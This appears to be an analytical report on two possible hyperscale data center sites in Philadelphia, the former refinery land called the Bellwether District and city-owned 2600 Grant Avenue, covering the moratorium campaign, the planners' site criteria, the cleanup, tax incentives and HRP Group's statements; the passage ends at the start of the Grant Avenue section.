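# The two possible hyperscale data center sites in Philadelphia: the Bellwether District and 2600 Grant Avenue

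## What the campaign said at City Hall

In September 2026, a coalition called No Data Centers in Philly pointed to two sites in Philadelphia where a developer could build a hyperscale data center, a very large building or campus of servers for artificial intelligence and cloud services. One is the Bellwether District, a 1,300-acre former oil refinery in South and Southwest Philadelphia owned by the developer HRP Group. The other is 2600 Grant Avenue, a city-owned property beside Northeast Philadelphia Airport. City officials said there was no data center proposal for either site, according to *Philly protesters demand city leaders prevent data center development* (2026), a report by WHYY, the city's public broadcaster. Six weeks later, DuChene still found no plans for either site (*Data Center Opponents Stage Halloween Protest at City Hall*, 2026).

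The officials' answer covers only proposals, meaning projects that a developer has announced or filed with a city agency. It is probably stronger evidence for Grant Avenue, because the city owns that land and would have to be a party to any deal there. At the Bellwether District, HRP could talk to a possible tenant for months before anyone at City Hall saw a drawing. In August, *Will a data center join the Philadelphia Bellwether District’s mix of manufacturers* (Perrin, 2026) noted that HRP had not reported a proposal either.

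### Data centers, megawatts and the grid

Philadelphia has had data centers for years without much argument. Data centers can be as small as a closet. Kariuki (2026), in *What's going on with AI data centers in Philly?*, defines hyperscale data centers as those larger than 60,000 square feet, with thousands of servers. City planners seem to use a higher threshold. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Planning Commission considers how — and if — data centers should be built* (2026), they counted eight smaller data centers already in the city, including a 25,000-square-foot building at the Navy Yard that is a quarter the size of the smallest hyperscale center now being built. That implies a threshold of about 100,000 square feet. Philadelphia has no hyperscale data center by either measure.

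Projects in the suburbs are closer to what the campaign fears. Amazon is building a 250-acre complex in Bucks County. In Upper Merion Township, the developer Brian O'Neill wanted to build five data centers totaling more than 4.6 million square feet. They would have averaged over 900,000 square feet each, more than 35 times the size of the Navy Yard building. The township's board rejected the proposal in August.

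Floor area is only a rough guide to a data center's size, though, and the usual measure is the electric power it draws. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use equal to one million watts, enough to run about 670 portable heaters at 1,500 watts each. A 100 MW data center at full power uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour. Governments have started to use megawatts to define which data centers their laws cover. Pennsylvania's new rules for large data centers, which Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August, apply above 25 MW of peak demand, as MeriTalk SLG (2026) reported. New York's moratorium, a temporary legal halt, starts at 50 MW, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Single projects in the region go well past both figures. WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* (2026) reports that a 300 MW plan across the river in New Jersey has cleared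 a second round of local approval.

Getting that much power to a site in Philadelphia would involve PECO, the city's electric utility and a subsidiary of Exelon, and PJM, which operates the regional high-voltage grid and reviews PECO's plans for new transmission equipment. Perrin reports that Exelon presented PJM with a proposal for a large new substation to supply a hypothetical data center at the Bellwether District. Grid filings also record a request for up to 500 MW from an unnamed Philadelphia customer. A request for power is not a proposal to build anything, but it makes the officials' answer of "no proposals" less complete than it sounds.

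### The rally of September 14

The campaign scheduled its rally for noon on a Monday, on the south side of City Hall. WHYY reported a crowd of about 100 that day, while DuChene, writing at the end of October, reported "200-some." In *Philadelphia residents launch 'No Data Centers in Philly' campaign*, Pileggi (2026) described the event as the campaign's launch, although some of the groups behind it had been organizing since at least the spring.

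Two of those groups did much of the talking. Philly Thrive, an environmental justice coalition from the neighborhoods around the old refinery, helped end refining there. Its board president, Sonya Sanders, spoke as a resident of Grays Ferry, near the Bellwether District, and so did its managing co-director, Shawmar Pitts, who grew up in Grays Ferry. The other group, People's Tech Project, is a Philadelphia organization whose executive director, Hannah Sassaman, also appears in *Pennsylvania is a Swing-State Case Study for Data Center Politics* (Hendrix, 2026). Senia Lopez, who lives near the northeastern site, also spoke. Both sites came from a Planning Commission survey of industrial land in July, and the campaign presented them that way, according to *Activists rally at City Hall, demand Philadelphia data center moratorium* (6abc Philadelphia, 2026).

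The campaign demanded a three-year moratorium on building data centers anywhere in the city. Speakers also described it as a pause until the city had strict regulations, which could take more or less than three years. Sanders asked officials to "press pause, write rules that protect us" and set up a process for residents to decide what goes into their neighborhoods.

Three years is long compared with pauses in other cities. Cleveland's council approved a three-month pause in July, with an option to extend it by up to three more months, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). A bill in the state legislature, Senator Katie Muth's SB1359, would also stop data centers across Pennsylvania for three years. Supporters rallied for it in Harrisburg in June, according to Food & Water Watch's *180+ Impacted Residents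 Rally For Data Center Moratorium in Harrisburg, PA* (2026). New York's halt has no fixed end. It lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, for which the governor set no deadline.

The organizers want a moratorium before anyone applies to build because they think one passed afterwards would come too late. DuChene describes residents of Upper Merion and other municipalities who pressed for strict local limits on data centers, then learned that the limits did not bind developers who had already applied. If Philadelphia's rules would work the same way, the lack of applications is a reason to act now. However, Upper Merion's rejection of the O'Neill plan suggests that a municipality can keep some power to refuse a project after the developer has applied.

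### The campaign's reasons

The campaign's main complaint was the lack of local rules. Organizers wrote in a press release that Philadelphia had no rules on where data centers could go or how to protect the communities around them. WHYY's *Protest planned Monday at Philadelphia City Hall for data center moratorium* quoted the release the day before the rally. Pitts called the lack of rules "a recipe for disaster." At the rally, Sassaman said, "A developer could break ground today," unless the city passed a moratorium.

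The planners' account supports a narrower claim. Their staff told the Planning Commission in July that the zoning code does not *specifically* regulate data centers, and suggested that a new law could create a category for them. General industrial zoning still applies, as do the other rules for large buildings. Marilyn Howarth, a University of Pennsylvania physician who has long studied contamination at the refinery, told Perrin that the city's strict air rules would be a significant obstacle to any data center. "Today" is therefore hard to take literally, although the code does lack a category for data centers.

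The other reasons concern what a data center does to the people around it. Sassaman's list was the most specific. She said that data centers could add "hundreds, if not thousands of dollars" to electricity bills, raise the temperature of a neighborhood by 5 or 15 degrees, give off a hum that never stops, and cause heavy pollution from natural gas. Pitts spoke of an industry that raises PECO bills, pollutes air and water and "powers surveillance." He had explained the part about bills to the radio reporter Nikki Schaffer in June, on the program *Around the Block*. A new data center needs new equipment on the grid, and in his view the cost of that equipment lands on ordinary customers. (Shapiro's August order is supposed to make developers pay for it.)

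These numbers are difficult to assess as the speakers gave them. As quoted, Sassaman didn't specify whether the hundreds of dollars were per month or per year. The temperature figure doesn't include a distance from the building. An earlier petition put data centers' water use at hundreds of thousands of gallons a day, while organizers at a June workshop said a large one can use up to five million. Both figures could be true of different buildings. None of the figures describes a data center at the Bellwether District or on Grant Avenue, because neither site has a design on which to base a calculation.

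Some people also worried about surveillance. Donna Greenberg of Center City told 6abc Philadelphia that she was scared of pollution, noise, and data centers "having access to information through surveillance." Mike Benson of Williamstown, New Jersey, said his biggest worry was what information the facilities could collect and how someone might use it. A pause in Philadelphia would do little about surveillance if the same servers were installed in Bucks County.

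People in Grays Ferry also care about what else the land could be used for. Sassaman said that residents there, when asked, want grocery stores and libraries close to home. Schaffer reported that neighbors lived for generations beside a refinery that they blame for cancer and asthma, and that Philly Thrive wants to keep another polluting business from taking its place. That history seems to explain much of the campaign's urgency. Pitts told Perrin, "I've been around long enough to see what's happening without the smoking gun."

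### How a possible site became "the project"

The campaign started with one site and a simpler demand. Organizers had earlier posted a petition to the City Council, *Protect Philly from Predatory Data Centers*, on Action Network, a website for activists. As of May 2026, the text mentioned only the Bellwether District, and its complaint was that developers "won't confirm or deny" plans for a massive data center there. The Planning Commission did not name Grant Avenue until July.

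The phrase about confirming and denying most likely comes from a public meeting in November 2025. The environmental advocate Mitch Chanin asked HRP whether a data center was a possible use of the refinery land, and the company's spokesperson, Amelia Chassé Alcivar, answered, "I cannot confirm … I cannot deny." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bellwether District could soon announce its first tenants* (2025) reports that she was declining to discuss any prospective tenant. That included DrinkPAK, a maker of canned drinks, even though its name was already on a permit application for a 1.4-million-square-foot warehouse. The petition therefore reports her answer fairly, but the answer is weak evidence either way about whether HRP had secured a data center.

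The petition also went further than the rally, calling on the Council to pledge "No data centers in Philly," with no end date. By September 17 it had more than 2,600 signatures, and news reports were describing it as a call for a pause or a freeze. Unless the organizers rewrote it over the summer, the signers supported keeping data centers out altogether, and it isn't clear how many would settle for three years.

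Over the same months, descriptions of the two sites became more definite than the facts supported. WHYY's photo captions from the rally are a small example. The caption for Sanders says she lives near "where a data center could be built" but, in the same sentence, describes her as speaking against "the project." Pitts's caption uses the same wording, and so does Lopez's, in WHYY's *Philadelphia residents say they need a moratorium, not a task force* (2026). Both articles state that there are no current proposals, so this looks like a caption writer's shorthand. But a reader who only skims the pictures and captions could think that two projects are planned, one at each end of the city.

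Some of the campaign's own material goes further than the earlier press release for the rally, which described two potential sites. On an Action Network event page titled *City Wide Town Hall*, People's Tech Project invited supporters to an online meeting on September 29 to discuss updates on "this data center in Philly" and how to stop it. The group wrote that Big Tech wants to reshape the city with "a massive data center," but did not name a developer or give an address.

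The difference is a practical one. A project has a developer and a size, and residents can check a claim about heat or water against its plans. A possible site has only acreage and zoning. Even a formal proposal may not amount to much: most of those in Pennsylvania are speculative and have no identified end user, according to the Pennsylvania Governor’s Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026). The two Philadelphia sites have not got even that far, at least in public. To know whether there is a project at either of them, and what it would mean for the neighbors, one would need answers to five questions:

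1. Where exactly would the data center stand, and how much of the land would it take up?
2. Who would develop it, and which company would use the servers?
3. How many megawatts would it draw, and has anyone asked PECO for them?
4. How much water would it need for cooling?
5. Which approvals would the developer have to get, and who could refuse them?

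## How the Planning Commission arrived at two sites

The campaign took both of its sites from a presentation that Amy Boyd, a city planner, gave on July 16, 2026, to the Philadelphia City Planning Commission, which guides land use in the city and advises the City Council on zoning. The commission's *Agenda* (2026) for that meeting lists her talk last, as "Information Only: Data Centers Issue Brief." The commissioners vote on action items, such as approving minutes, but not on information items, so they didn't approve or recommend either site for a data center.

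Boyd said her colleagues wanted to be prepared for "when the topic becomes more pressing in our city." Her briefing covered the effects of data centers on jobs, energy and health, the current zoning law, and the parts of Philadelphia that could hold a large one. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's report of the meeting and from what Bruce Bohri, a spokesperson for the commission, later told Perrin. The commission's *Recordings of public meetings* page has videos going back to April 2020. Written minutes can take much longer to appear, and those of a February meeting were still awaiting approval the day Boyd spoke.

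### Three criteria

Bohri said that 2600 Grant Avenue and the Bellwether District, at 3143 W. Passyunk Avenue, qualified because each is over 40 acres, zoned for industrial use and vacant. No other site in the city met all three criteria. Neither Bohri nor the newspaper said how many properties failed only one of them.

Forty acres is about 1.74 million square feet. The smallest hyperscale data center by the planners' measure is roughly 100,000 square feet and would cover less than 6% of that on a single floor, so the planners were evidently looking for room for a much bigger project. WHYY's *Data centers explained* mentions a plan, since withdrawn, for a 2-million-square-foot data center in the Conshohocken area, northwest of the city. On one floor, that building would cover 46 acres, not counting space for electrical equipment, cooling or roads. Forty acres is therefore a reasonable minimum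 for a campus, but strict for a single building, especially one with several floors. A 10-acre minimum could well have produced a longer list of sites.

Industrial zoning already allows heavy uses, so a developer might not need the city to change the zoning. The commission says the Bellwether District has the same zoning as a data center in north Center City, though that one is far smaller.

The planners seem to have applied the vacancy criterion loosely. HRP has already built two of about a dozen planned warehouses at the Bellwether District, which the newspaper calls "mostly undeveloped," and has signed two major tenants. Vacancy can also change quickly. The refinery at the Bellwether District, the larger of the two sites, ran until a fire in 2019, so the same search in 2018 would have rejected it. If another big plant closed, the list could grow to three.

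Any other site in Philadelphia would require a developer to combine properties and change the zoning, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Combining properties means buying neighboring lots, often from several owners, any of whom could refuse to sell or hold out for more money. Changing the zoning takes an act of the City Council. Developers do both for valuable projects, and they can also buy a working industrial property and clear it, so "only two sites" is best understood as only two that are ready without those extra steps. Still, the cost of city real estate is already one reason data centers are going to more rural areas, as Perrin notes, and a company that can build there has little reason to spend years assembling 40 acres in Philadelphia.

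### The data centers already in the city

The eight smaller data centers that Boyd counted date from when few people objected to them. One of them, 365 Data Center, is at 3701 Market Street in University City, the district around the University of Pennsylvania and Drexel University. The one at the Navy Yard, a former naval base in South Philadelphia, is at 4775 League Island Boulevard.

Other counts are higher, mostly because they cover a larger area. The Delaware Valley Regional Planning Commission (DVRPC), which plans for the city and its suburbs, counted 20 existing data centers and seven proposed ones across Greater Philadelphia as of March 2026 (*New Report Examines Data Centers, Provides Planning Insights for Local Governments*). WHYY puts the local number in the dozens, using maps from Data Center Map and Business Insider. These maps may well include small facilities that the planners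 left out.

The eight existing centers are weak evidence that a hyperscale developer would want to come to Philadelphia. Older data centers in cities often depend on being close to customers and to the cables of many network companies. One at Broad and Callowhill streets, for example, is advertised as the most interconnected in Pennsylvania. A hyperscale center also needs network connections, but it needs far more land and electricity than an older building can usually offer.

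### Jobs, electricity and water

Judging by the brief's employment figures, a data center would probably not replace the jobs lost at the refinery. Boyd said that many of the jobs and tax benefits come during construction, when a project can employ up to 1,500 well-paid union workers. Afterwards, a data center has about one worker for every 5,000 square feet, or roughly 13% of the jobs in a standard warehouse of similar size. At that rate, a 100,000-square-foot center would have 20 permanent workers, and one as big as the 1.4-million-square-foot warehouse that DrinkPAK planned at the Bellwether District would have 280.

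The warehouse comparison is less certain than the count of data center jobs. If one worker per 5,000 square feet is 13% of the warehouse figure, the warehouse has about one worker per 650 square feet, or more than 2,100 workers in a building of DrinkPAK's size. That sounds like a busy center for packing online orders, and many warehouses that mainly store goods need far fewer people. The real gap could therefore be much smaller than 13% suggests, although a data center would probably still employ fewer people than most warehouses.

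Commission member Pat Eiding, a former head of the Philadelphia AFL-CIO, the city's federation of labor unions, thought Boyd's figure might be too low. He wasn't sure it accounted for "the amount of maintenance that goes on in these critical facilities," and he asked for research on the hours of work involved. Boyd's permanent jobs included technical and maintenance staff, but Eiding's question is fair because outside contractors may do a lot of the upkeep without appearing on a data center's payroll. Counting contractors could raise the number of jobs considerably, but they would have to add almost seven full-time jobs for every one Boyd counted before the data center matched her warehouse.

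Boyd reported that data centers use 4% of the nation's electricity and that this share could reach 12% by 2035. The amount they use would then more than triple if total national use also grew, which is likely given the added demand. Local energy companies have already had to make large investments to serve data centers. Boyd also said data centers are among the country's 10 largest water-consuming industries.

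These figures explain why planners in many places are worried, but like the campaign's numbers, they can't be used to produce an estimate for either site. The national ranking for water doesn't include a figure in gallons.

### The reaction

More than a dozen community groups and other activists opposed bringing large data centers to the city, and nobody spoke in favor. Two months before the rally at City Hall, speakers repeatedly asked for a moratorium like New York's. Many expected the electricity to come from fossil fuels, and some worried about the effects on health. Others objected that customers would pay for grid improvements through higher bills. Linnea Bond, the environment and health education director at Physicians for Social Responsibility Pennsylvania, said rising costs were already leaving people unable to pay their bills, which she called "a huge health issue" and "a huge affordability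 issue."

Public comment at a planning meeting is a poor measure of citywide opinion, because people who strongly object are the most likely to attend at one o'clock on a Thursday. Around the same time, in June and July, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Policy Center surveyed US adults and found that 61% opposed new data centers in their area, Kariuki reports. Opposition had grown since the center's previous survey in February and March. Opposition in Philadelphia could be higher or lower than the national figure.

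Some of the protest focused on Grant Avenue because the city owns it. Octavia Howell, the commission's director, replied that her staff had only looked for industrial land of a size that could attract someone "curious about data centers." She added, "There is no proposal that this research is responding to." Bohri later told Perrin that the planners "in no way intended to advertise these sites to developers or the public."

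There is no obvious reason to doubt either of them. Planners routinely study a land use before anyone applies for it, and Boyd's staff also used the brief to suggest a new zoning category. But a public presentation that names the two most suitable sites in a city can advertise them even if that isn't the intent. The effect on developers was probably small, since acreage, zoning and ownership are public and a company looking for a site could run the same search. Rumors had also linked the Bellwether District with a data center long before July. The effect on residents was larger, because the meeting gave people in the Northeast a specific site to worry about, and by September the campaign was naming that site alongside the refinery land.

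### What the criteria left out

None of the three criteria concerns electricity, which is usually the hardest thing for a hyperscale developer to obtain. DVRPC, the regional planning agency, gives local governments broader advice, noting that a data center may need reliable power and water, digital infrastructure, and skilled workers to build and run it, depending on the location. Philadelphia would probably do well on workers and digital connections. Power and water are harder to judge and vary across the city.

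Boyd's brief discussed electricity and water, but the figures reported from it are national. Neither The Philadelphia Inquirer nor Perrin describes any check of the grid or water mains near the two sites. Some local evidence on power already existed, because Exelon's substation proposal for the Bellwether District had come to light in April, three months before the commission met. That proposal could make the refinery land a more realistic candidate than Grant Avenue, but both sites met the planners' criteria.

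Contamination was not a criterion either. The refinery left polluted soil at the Bellwether District, and the cleanup will make the land fit only for nonresidential use. That does not rule out a data center, but the condition of the ground could still affect where a developer builds and at what cost. The Grant Avenue site is next to an airport, and aviation rules can limit the height of buildings and construction cranes near a runway, even on large, vacant properties zoned for industry.

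The planners also did not require that a site's owner be willing to sell or lease. Grant Avenue qualified even though Howell said the city was not considering a data center on its own land there. A private owner with better-paying tenants could also turn down a data center, however suitable the land.

A site that passed the search might still have too little power or an owner who wants something else, and a developer willing to build upwards on 15 acres or buy out an existing business might be able to use one that failed. The result is good evidence that land and industrial zoning would not be the main obstacles at these two sites, but only weak evidence that a data center is likely at either. It also doesn't rule out data centers elsewhere in the city.

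On September 16, two days after the rally, Mayor Cherelle Parker signed an order creating a task force on hyperscale data centers, with a report due by June 30, 2027. The task force will recommend potential sites and rules on the placement and size of buildings, according to PhillyVoice's *Task force to evaluate potential impacts of data centers in Philly* (2026). It will also study energy, water, health, safety, the environment, jobs and costs to the city, as Scrivens (2026) reported in *Philadelphia launches data center task force amid concerns over energy and environment*. If the task force uses its findings on those subjects to choose sites, and not just to write rules for them, its list may differ from the one Boyd presented in July.

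## The Bellwether District and its owner

The Bellwether District lies along the Schuylkill River in South and Southwest Philadelphia and covers nearly 2% of the city. Center City, the airport and two interstate highways are all less than three miles away, and rail lines and a port are nearby, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's page on the development. Most of this matters more to a warehouse than to a data center, which gets few deliveries once its servers are running. A data center developer would care more that one company owns all 1,300 acres and what that company wants to do with them.

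### The refinery and the sale

Companies used parts of the land for petroleum from the Civil War era on, and the refinery there became the largest on the East Coast. Sunoco sold it to Philadelphia Energy Solutions (PES) in 2012. In June 2019, a fire and several explosions released hydrofluoric acid into the air and ended refining at the site. PES went bankrupt and laid off more than 1,000 people, according to WHYY's *Warehouse construction begins at former South Philly refinery site*.

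The refinery had been the city's biggest source of particulate pollution, the local news site Billy Penn reported, and had produced 16% of Philadelphia's carbon footprint. Months after the explosion, tests still found the carcinogen benzene at nearly five times the federal standard, according to PhillyVoice's *Company that cans White Claw, Monster Energy and others to open* (2025).

The Chicago developer Hilco Redevelopment Partners bought the property out of bankruptcy in 2020. Reported prices range from $222 million in PhillyVoice to $225.5 million in WHYY's *The Bellwether District*, or a little over $170,000 an acre. Perrin reports that a company hoping to restart the refinery had made a financially better bid. Hilco promised a distribution hub instead, and in 2021 it renamed the land the Bellwether District. The developer later separated from its parent, Hilco Global, and now calls itself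 HRP Group.

HRP has since removed 950 miles of pipe, 300 tanks, more than 100 buildings and some 18 million gallons of oil and other hydrocarbons. *From petroleum to wine* (Haynes and Capocelli, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this is 99% of the old petroleum products and 90% of the pipeline. The 99% most likely refers to what was left in tanks and pipes, because the soil cleanup will go on for years. If the 950 miles of pipe are that 90%, roughly 100 miles remain, and some of that could obstruct digging for foundations or cable trenches.

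HRP also had to raise the southern end of the property, where the river came onto the land, using soil from elsewhere on the site. Julianna Connolly, who runs the company's cleanup work, told visitors that buying soil from outside would have been too expensive for the project to go ahead. The company says it is raising the whole site above the 100-year floodplain, where the chance of a flood is 1% in any year, and the buildings above the 500-year floodplain. That would make the land safer for electrical equipment. David Steinberg, an environmental activist who took a tour in October 2025, wondered whether the floodwater would now go to the surrounding neighborhoods.

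### What HRP has built and leased

HRP expects to invest more than $4 billion in about 14 million square feet of buildings. Most of the space would be in about 14 large buildings on a 750-acre industrial campus in the south. A 250-acre innovation campus to the north, closer to Grays Ferry and University City, would have smaller buildings, mainly for life sciences and technology companies. The two campuses cover 1,000 acres, and the site's other 300 probably include roads, stormwater ponds and land along the river.

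So far, four buildings are either finished or have a tenant:

| Building | Campus | Floor area (square feet) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warehouse | Industrial | 326,000 | Finished in 2025, no announced tenant |
| Second warehouse | Industrial | 727,000 | Finished in 2025, no announced tenant |
| DrinkPAK cannery | Industrial | 1,400,000 | Leased, due to open in 2027 |
| TerraPower Isotopes plant | Innovation | 250,000 | Leased, custom-built for the tenant |

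DrinkPAK's lease became public in December 2025. TerraPower Isotopes, which makes radioactive material for cancer drugs, followed in March 2026. It had considered more than 350 sites nationwide, according to *TerraPower Isotopes Anchors 250,000 Square-foot Built-to-Suite Manufacturing Facility* (Bonnstetter, 2026), an announcement from the real estate broker JLL. HRP doesn't appear to have announced another tenant since. More companies have expressed interest in the site, according to *The Bellwether District* (Ballard Spahr, 2026), but Ballard Spahr is a law firm that works on the development and has a reason to sound optimistic.

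Together, the four buildings come to 2.7 million square feet, or 19% of the plan. DrinkPAK's plant will use 74.8 acres, including parking and truck areas, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Bellwether District announced its first tenant, DrinkPAK, bringing 174 jobs* (2025). If the two finished warehouses use as much land per square foot of building, all three would take up about 130 acres of the industrial campus and leave around 620. Amazon's 250-acre complex in Bucks County would fit on that remaining land twice. HRP has already planned warehouses and roads for much of it, so a data center would have to replace some of them, which is much easier before they are built.

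The two tenants also complicate the planners' comparison between data centers and warehouses. DrinkPAK expects to create 174 jobs over three years, or about one for every 8,000 square feet. A data center the size of its cannery would employ more people, with 280 workers at the planners' rate. TerraPower would employ far more people for its size, with 225 planned jobs, or one per 1,100 square feet. HRP has publicly projected up to 19,000 permanent jobs across the district, or one per 740 square feet. Either a data center or another cannery would make that total harder to reach.

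A data center the same size as DrinkPAK's plant would need far fewer trucks once it was running, so neighbors might prefer it in that respect. DrinkPAK's permit shows nearly 200 truck loading spaces. In WHYY's *South Philly's Bellwether District has its first tenant*, Shawmar Pitts of Philly Thrive said the trucks were the first thing he thought of when he heard about the plant.

### What HRP has said about a data center

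HRP has neither announced a data center nor ruled one out. When the company gave public tours in October 2025, Amelia Chassé Alcivar, its head of corporate affairs, said she expected the industrial campus to attract logistics and e-commerce companies. Cold storage, large-scale manufacturing, stores, gyms and restaurants were also possible. The list that Billy Penn reported didn't mention data centers, but it ended with other nonresidential uses, which could include them.

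At the November 2025 meeting where Alcivar declined to confirm or deny a data center, she told the audience to be cautious about press reports that neither HRP nor the tenant had confirmed on the record. She also said there were no plans for a "traditional power plant" at the site. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, her statement left open a less traditional kind, because a union official had recently said a cogeneration plant was under discussion. Cogeneration plants produce both electricity and usable heat. A data center could use the electricity, but factories often use both, so the official's remark is only weak evidence that HRP had a data center in mind.

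Alcivar also said that HRP was in "late-stage negotiations" with several possible tenants. DrinkPAK's announcement came within weeks and TerraPower's about four months later. She could have meant mostly those two, so there is less reason to suspect that a data center was among the possible tenants.

HRP made its most informative statement in December 2025, when Alcivar gave an interview to the news site Technical.ly. According to Perrin, she said the company wasn't building data centers speculatively, that is, before a tenant had committed, and wouldn't discuss specific tenants, but was "certainly entertaining those conversations." This goes further than her answer in November because it suggests that HRP would at least consider a data center. However, "entertaining" could mean anything from taking a broker's phone call to negotiating a lease. Perrin directly quotes only the four words above,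 so it isn't clear who HRP was talking to or how far the conversations had got.

By the end of August 2026, HRP still reported no data center proposal and had not commented on how likely one was. Alcivar's statement to Perrin was about green building certification, solar-ready roofs and the 10,000 trees the company plans to plant. Donna Henry, who directs the Southwest Community Development Corporation and sits on the site's community advisory panel, had not heard of a proposal either. HRP doesn't seem to have said anything more definite since.

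The simplest explanation is that HRP would take a data center tenant on good terms and hasn't found one. It may instead be negotiating with one and have agreed to keep quiet. Its public statements would probably sound much the same either way, as they did with DrinkPAK. DrinkPAK's name appeared on a city permit application in October 2025, about two months before the official announcement. Residents who want early warning of a data center could watch for permit applications, although a tenant could apply under a less recognizable name.

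### Who would run it

HRP built its first two warehouses without a tenant, but it is more cautious about data centers. Many companies can use an ordinary warehouse, so HRP can build one and wait for a tenant. A data center costs much more per square foot, and its wiring and cooling depend on the servers that will go inside. If HRP built one without a tenant and guessed wrong about the servers, it could be left with an expensive building that no company wanted.

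HRP applies the same rule to its innovation campus. Amanda Mazie, who oversees mixed-use development at HRP, said of the campus in October 2025: "We need a tenant to kind of come and tell us what they want." JLL is offering two more buildings there on those terms, both for delivery in 2027. HRP's refusal to build a data center without a tenant is therefore not a sign that it would be reluctant to build one for a paying customer.

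If HRP keeps to this approach, it would most likely be the landlord, and another company would run the data center. That company could be a technology firm like Amazon, using the servers for its own business, or a specialist operator that rents space to several technology firms. With a specialist, residents might learn who held the lease but not whose servers were in the building. HRP could also sell part of the land, and then the buyer would be the developer.

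Without a tenant, HRP would have only rough estimates to share with the neighbors about a data center's size and its use of power and water, because these depend largely on the tenant's design. Electricity is a partial exception, because new grid equipment can take years to build and somebody may have to request it before signing a lease. The unnamed Philadelphia customer that asked for up to 500 MW could be HRP, a possible tenant, or someone with no connection to the company.

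### The cleanup

Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) runs the state's Land Recycling Program, usually called Act 2, which relieves polluters and landowners of liability for private land once they clean it up to an agreed standard. At the Bellwether District, Sunoco is responsible for contamination up to 2012 and HRP for later contamination, including 12 spots where the refinery released contaminants in its last years or during demolition.

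The two companies only have to make the land fit for nonresidential use. HRP plans to send some soil elsewhere but leave much of the contaminated soil in place and cover it with asphalt, buildings and parking lots. Mira Olson, an environmental engineer at Drexel University, told Perrin that this can be acceptable on industrial land, but that water can get in through cracks and carry pollutants away.

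The dispute about lead concerns the areas left uncovered. Sunoco has to clean those to 2,240 parts per million, more than twice Pennsylvania's usual limit of 1,000 for nonresidential land. Both are direct-contact standards, meant to protect people who might touch or swallow the soil. DEP considers the higher limit safe for nonresidential use of this site. Olson disagrees, as do Marilyn Howarth, the University of Pennsylvania physician, and Russell Zerbo of the Clean Air Council, who said there is "no safe amount of lead."

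The lead standard would be a small problem for a data center, because roofs and pavement would cover most of the ground and few people would work there. In that respect, the land suits a data center better than it suits a business whose employees or customers spend a lot of time outdoors. The greatest exposure would probably come during construction, when workers dig up the soil. A builder would have to pay to handle that soil and to keep gasoline vapors out of the building, as HRP has done with the warehouses. These costs are a reason to prefer clean suburban farmland, but they are probably small compared with the cost of the servers.

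### The deed restriction

Sunoco also limited how the land could be used after it sold the refinery. A 2012 deed restriction, which DEP approved, allowed only energy and chemical production and specifically ruled out homes, schools and parks. Those terms would almost certainly have prohibited both a data center and DrinkPAK's cannery.

The requirement for energy or chemical production ended in 2020 to make the sale to HRP possible. A new agreement, called a consent order, kept the ban on homes, schools and parks. Nothing in Perrin's account of that order would stop a data center, but the order itself could contain a condition that affects one, such as a condition on digging or groundwater use.

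Howarth called it "a terrible injustice" that the agreement gave up 1,300 acres in the middle of the city without the public's knowledge. DEP spokesperson Robyn Briggs answered that under Act 2 the cleanup has to match the planned and actual use of the land, and she pointed to the deed restriction. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the restriction justified a lighter cleanup, which left the land unsuitable for the uses the restriction ruled out. But Howarth's alternative would have been very expensive after well over a century of pollution, and the bankruptcy court that handled the sale had little reason to consider it.

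The restriction may make a data center slightly more likely by ruling out some competing uses of the land. Housing and parks, which many of the plan's critics wanted, can't be built unless somebody pays for a second cleanup. Grays Ferry residents asked for a grocery store and a library. The grocery store might still be possible, since it is a nonresidential use and Alcivar included stores in her list of possible tenants. The library is less certain, because it depends on whether the order treats it as a sensitive use, like a school.

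### Tax breaks

Tenants of the district can pay less in some state and local taxes through the Keystone Opportunity Zone program, which Pennsylvania uses to attract businesses to particular areas. The City Council voted unanimously in 2024 to extend these benefits at the site for 10 years. DrinkPAK plans to use them, along with a separate tax break for manufacturers that increase their payroll. It also received a $2 million state grant. Holly Schroeder, a vice president at the company, told WHYY that the incentives were "important factors in our decision making."

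In its leasing brochure for the innovation campus, HRP Group (2026) also offers tenants a chance to reduce their property taxes significantly by making agreed payments to the city instead. Tenants can apply for a foreign-trade zone, where imported goods count as outside US customs territory. That would help a company that imports goods and ships them on, but would probably matter little to a data center.

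The public descriptions of these programs at the Bellwether District don't mention data centers, so a data center might qualify on the same terms as any other tenant, depending on each program's detailed rules. If so, the city would collect less from it than the size of the investment suggests. Pitts has complained that tax breaks will reduce what DrinkPAK contributes while its trucks make the air worse. This complaint would apply about equally to a data center, since neither business employs many people for its size.

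### The community benefits commitment

The week after the Council's vote, HRP announced a community benefits commitment to the neighborhoods around the site. Sixteen community groups signed it. HRP pledged to invest in local job training, complete infrastructure upgrades and minimize the site's carbon footprint, according to PhillyVoice.

The amount of money is less clear. Perrin calls it a $10 million commitment, while WHYY reports that a new nonprofit will distribute at least $1 million over 10 years, with the total depending on how well HRP leases its buildings. Both figures could be right if $10 million is what HRP would pay once the district is mostly full, or if it includes spending outside the nonprofit's fund. The neighborhoods can count on an amount much closer to $1 million, or $100,000 a year.

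Tying the fund to leasing also gives the community groups a small financial interest in any large tenant, including a data center. The promise to minimize carbon emissions weighs against a hyperscale data center, which could use far more electricity than a warehouse. But "minimize" is vague, and HRP could argue that it had minimized a very large data center's emissions by putting solar panels on the roof.

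Philly Thrive negotiated with HRP separately from the main advisory panel and did not sign the 2024 agreement. Pitts said the group wanted a more thorough cleanup and a ban on harmful construction. HRP went ahead without the group's approval, and Pitts said the company "just wanted to step right over us." Two years later, Philly Thrive is asking the City Council for a moratorium on data centers. A ban on harmful construction in that agreement might have covered data centers at this site, if it was worded clearly enough and the groups could enforce it.

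The commitment probably doesn't restrict data centers. No published account of it mentions them, and if there were a restriction, Alcivar could have said so at the public meeting in November 2025.

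## 2600 Grant Avenue, the city-owned land by Northeast Philadelphia Airport

Much less information is public about 2600 Grant Avenue than about the Bellwether District. The Philadelphia Inquirer called it a city-owned property by Northeast Philadelphia Airport, but news coverage doesn't give its exact acreage, its zoning class or the city department in charge of it. As of September 2026, nobody had reported a developer or any power or water figures for the site.

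### The land and its surroundings

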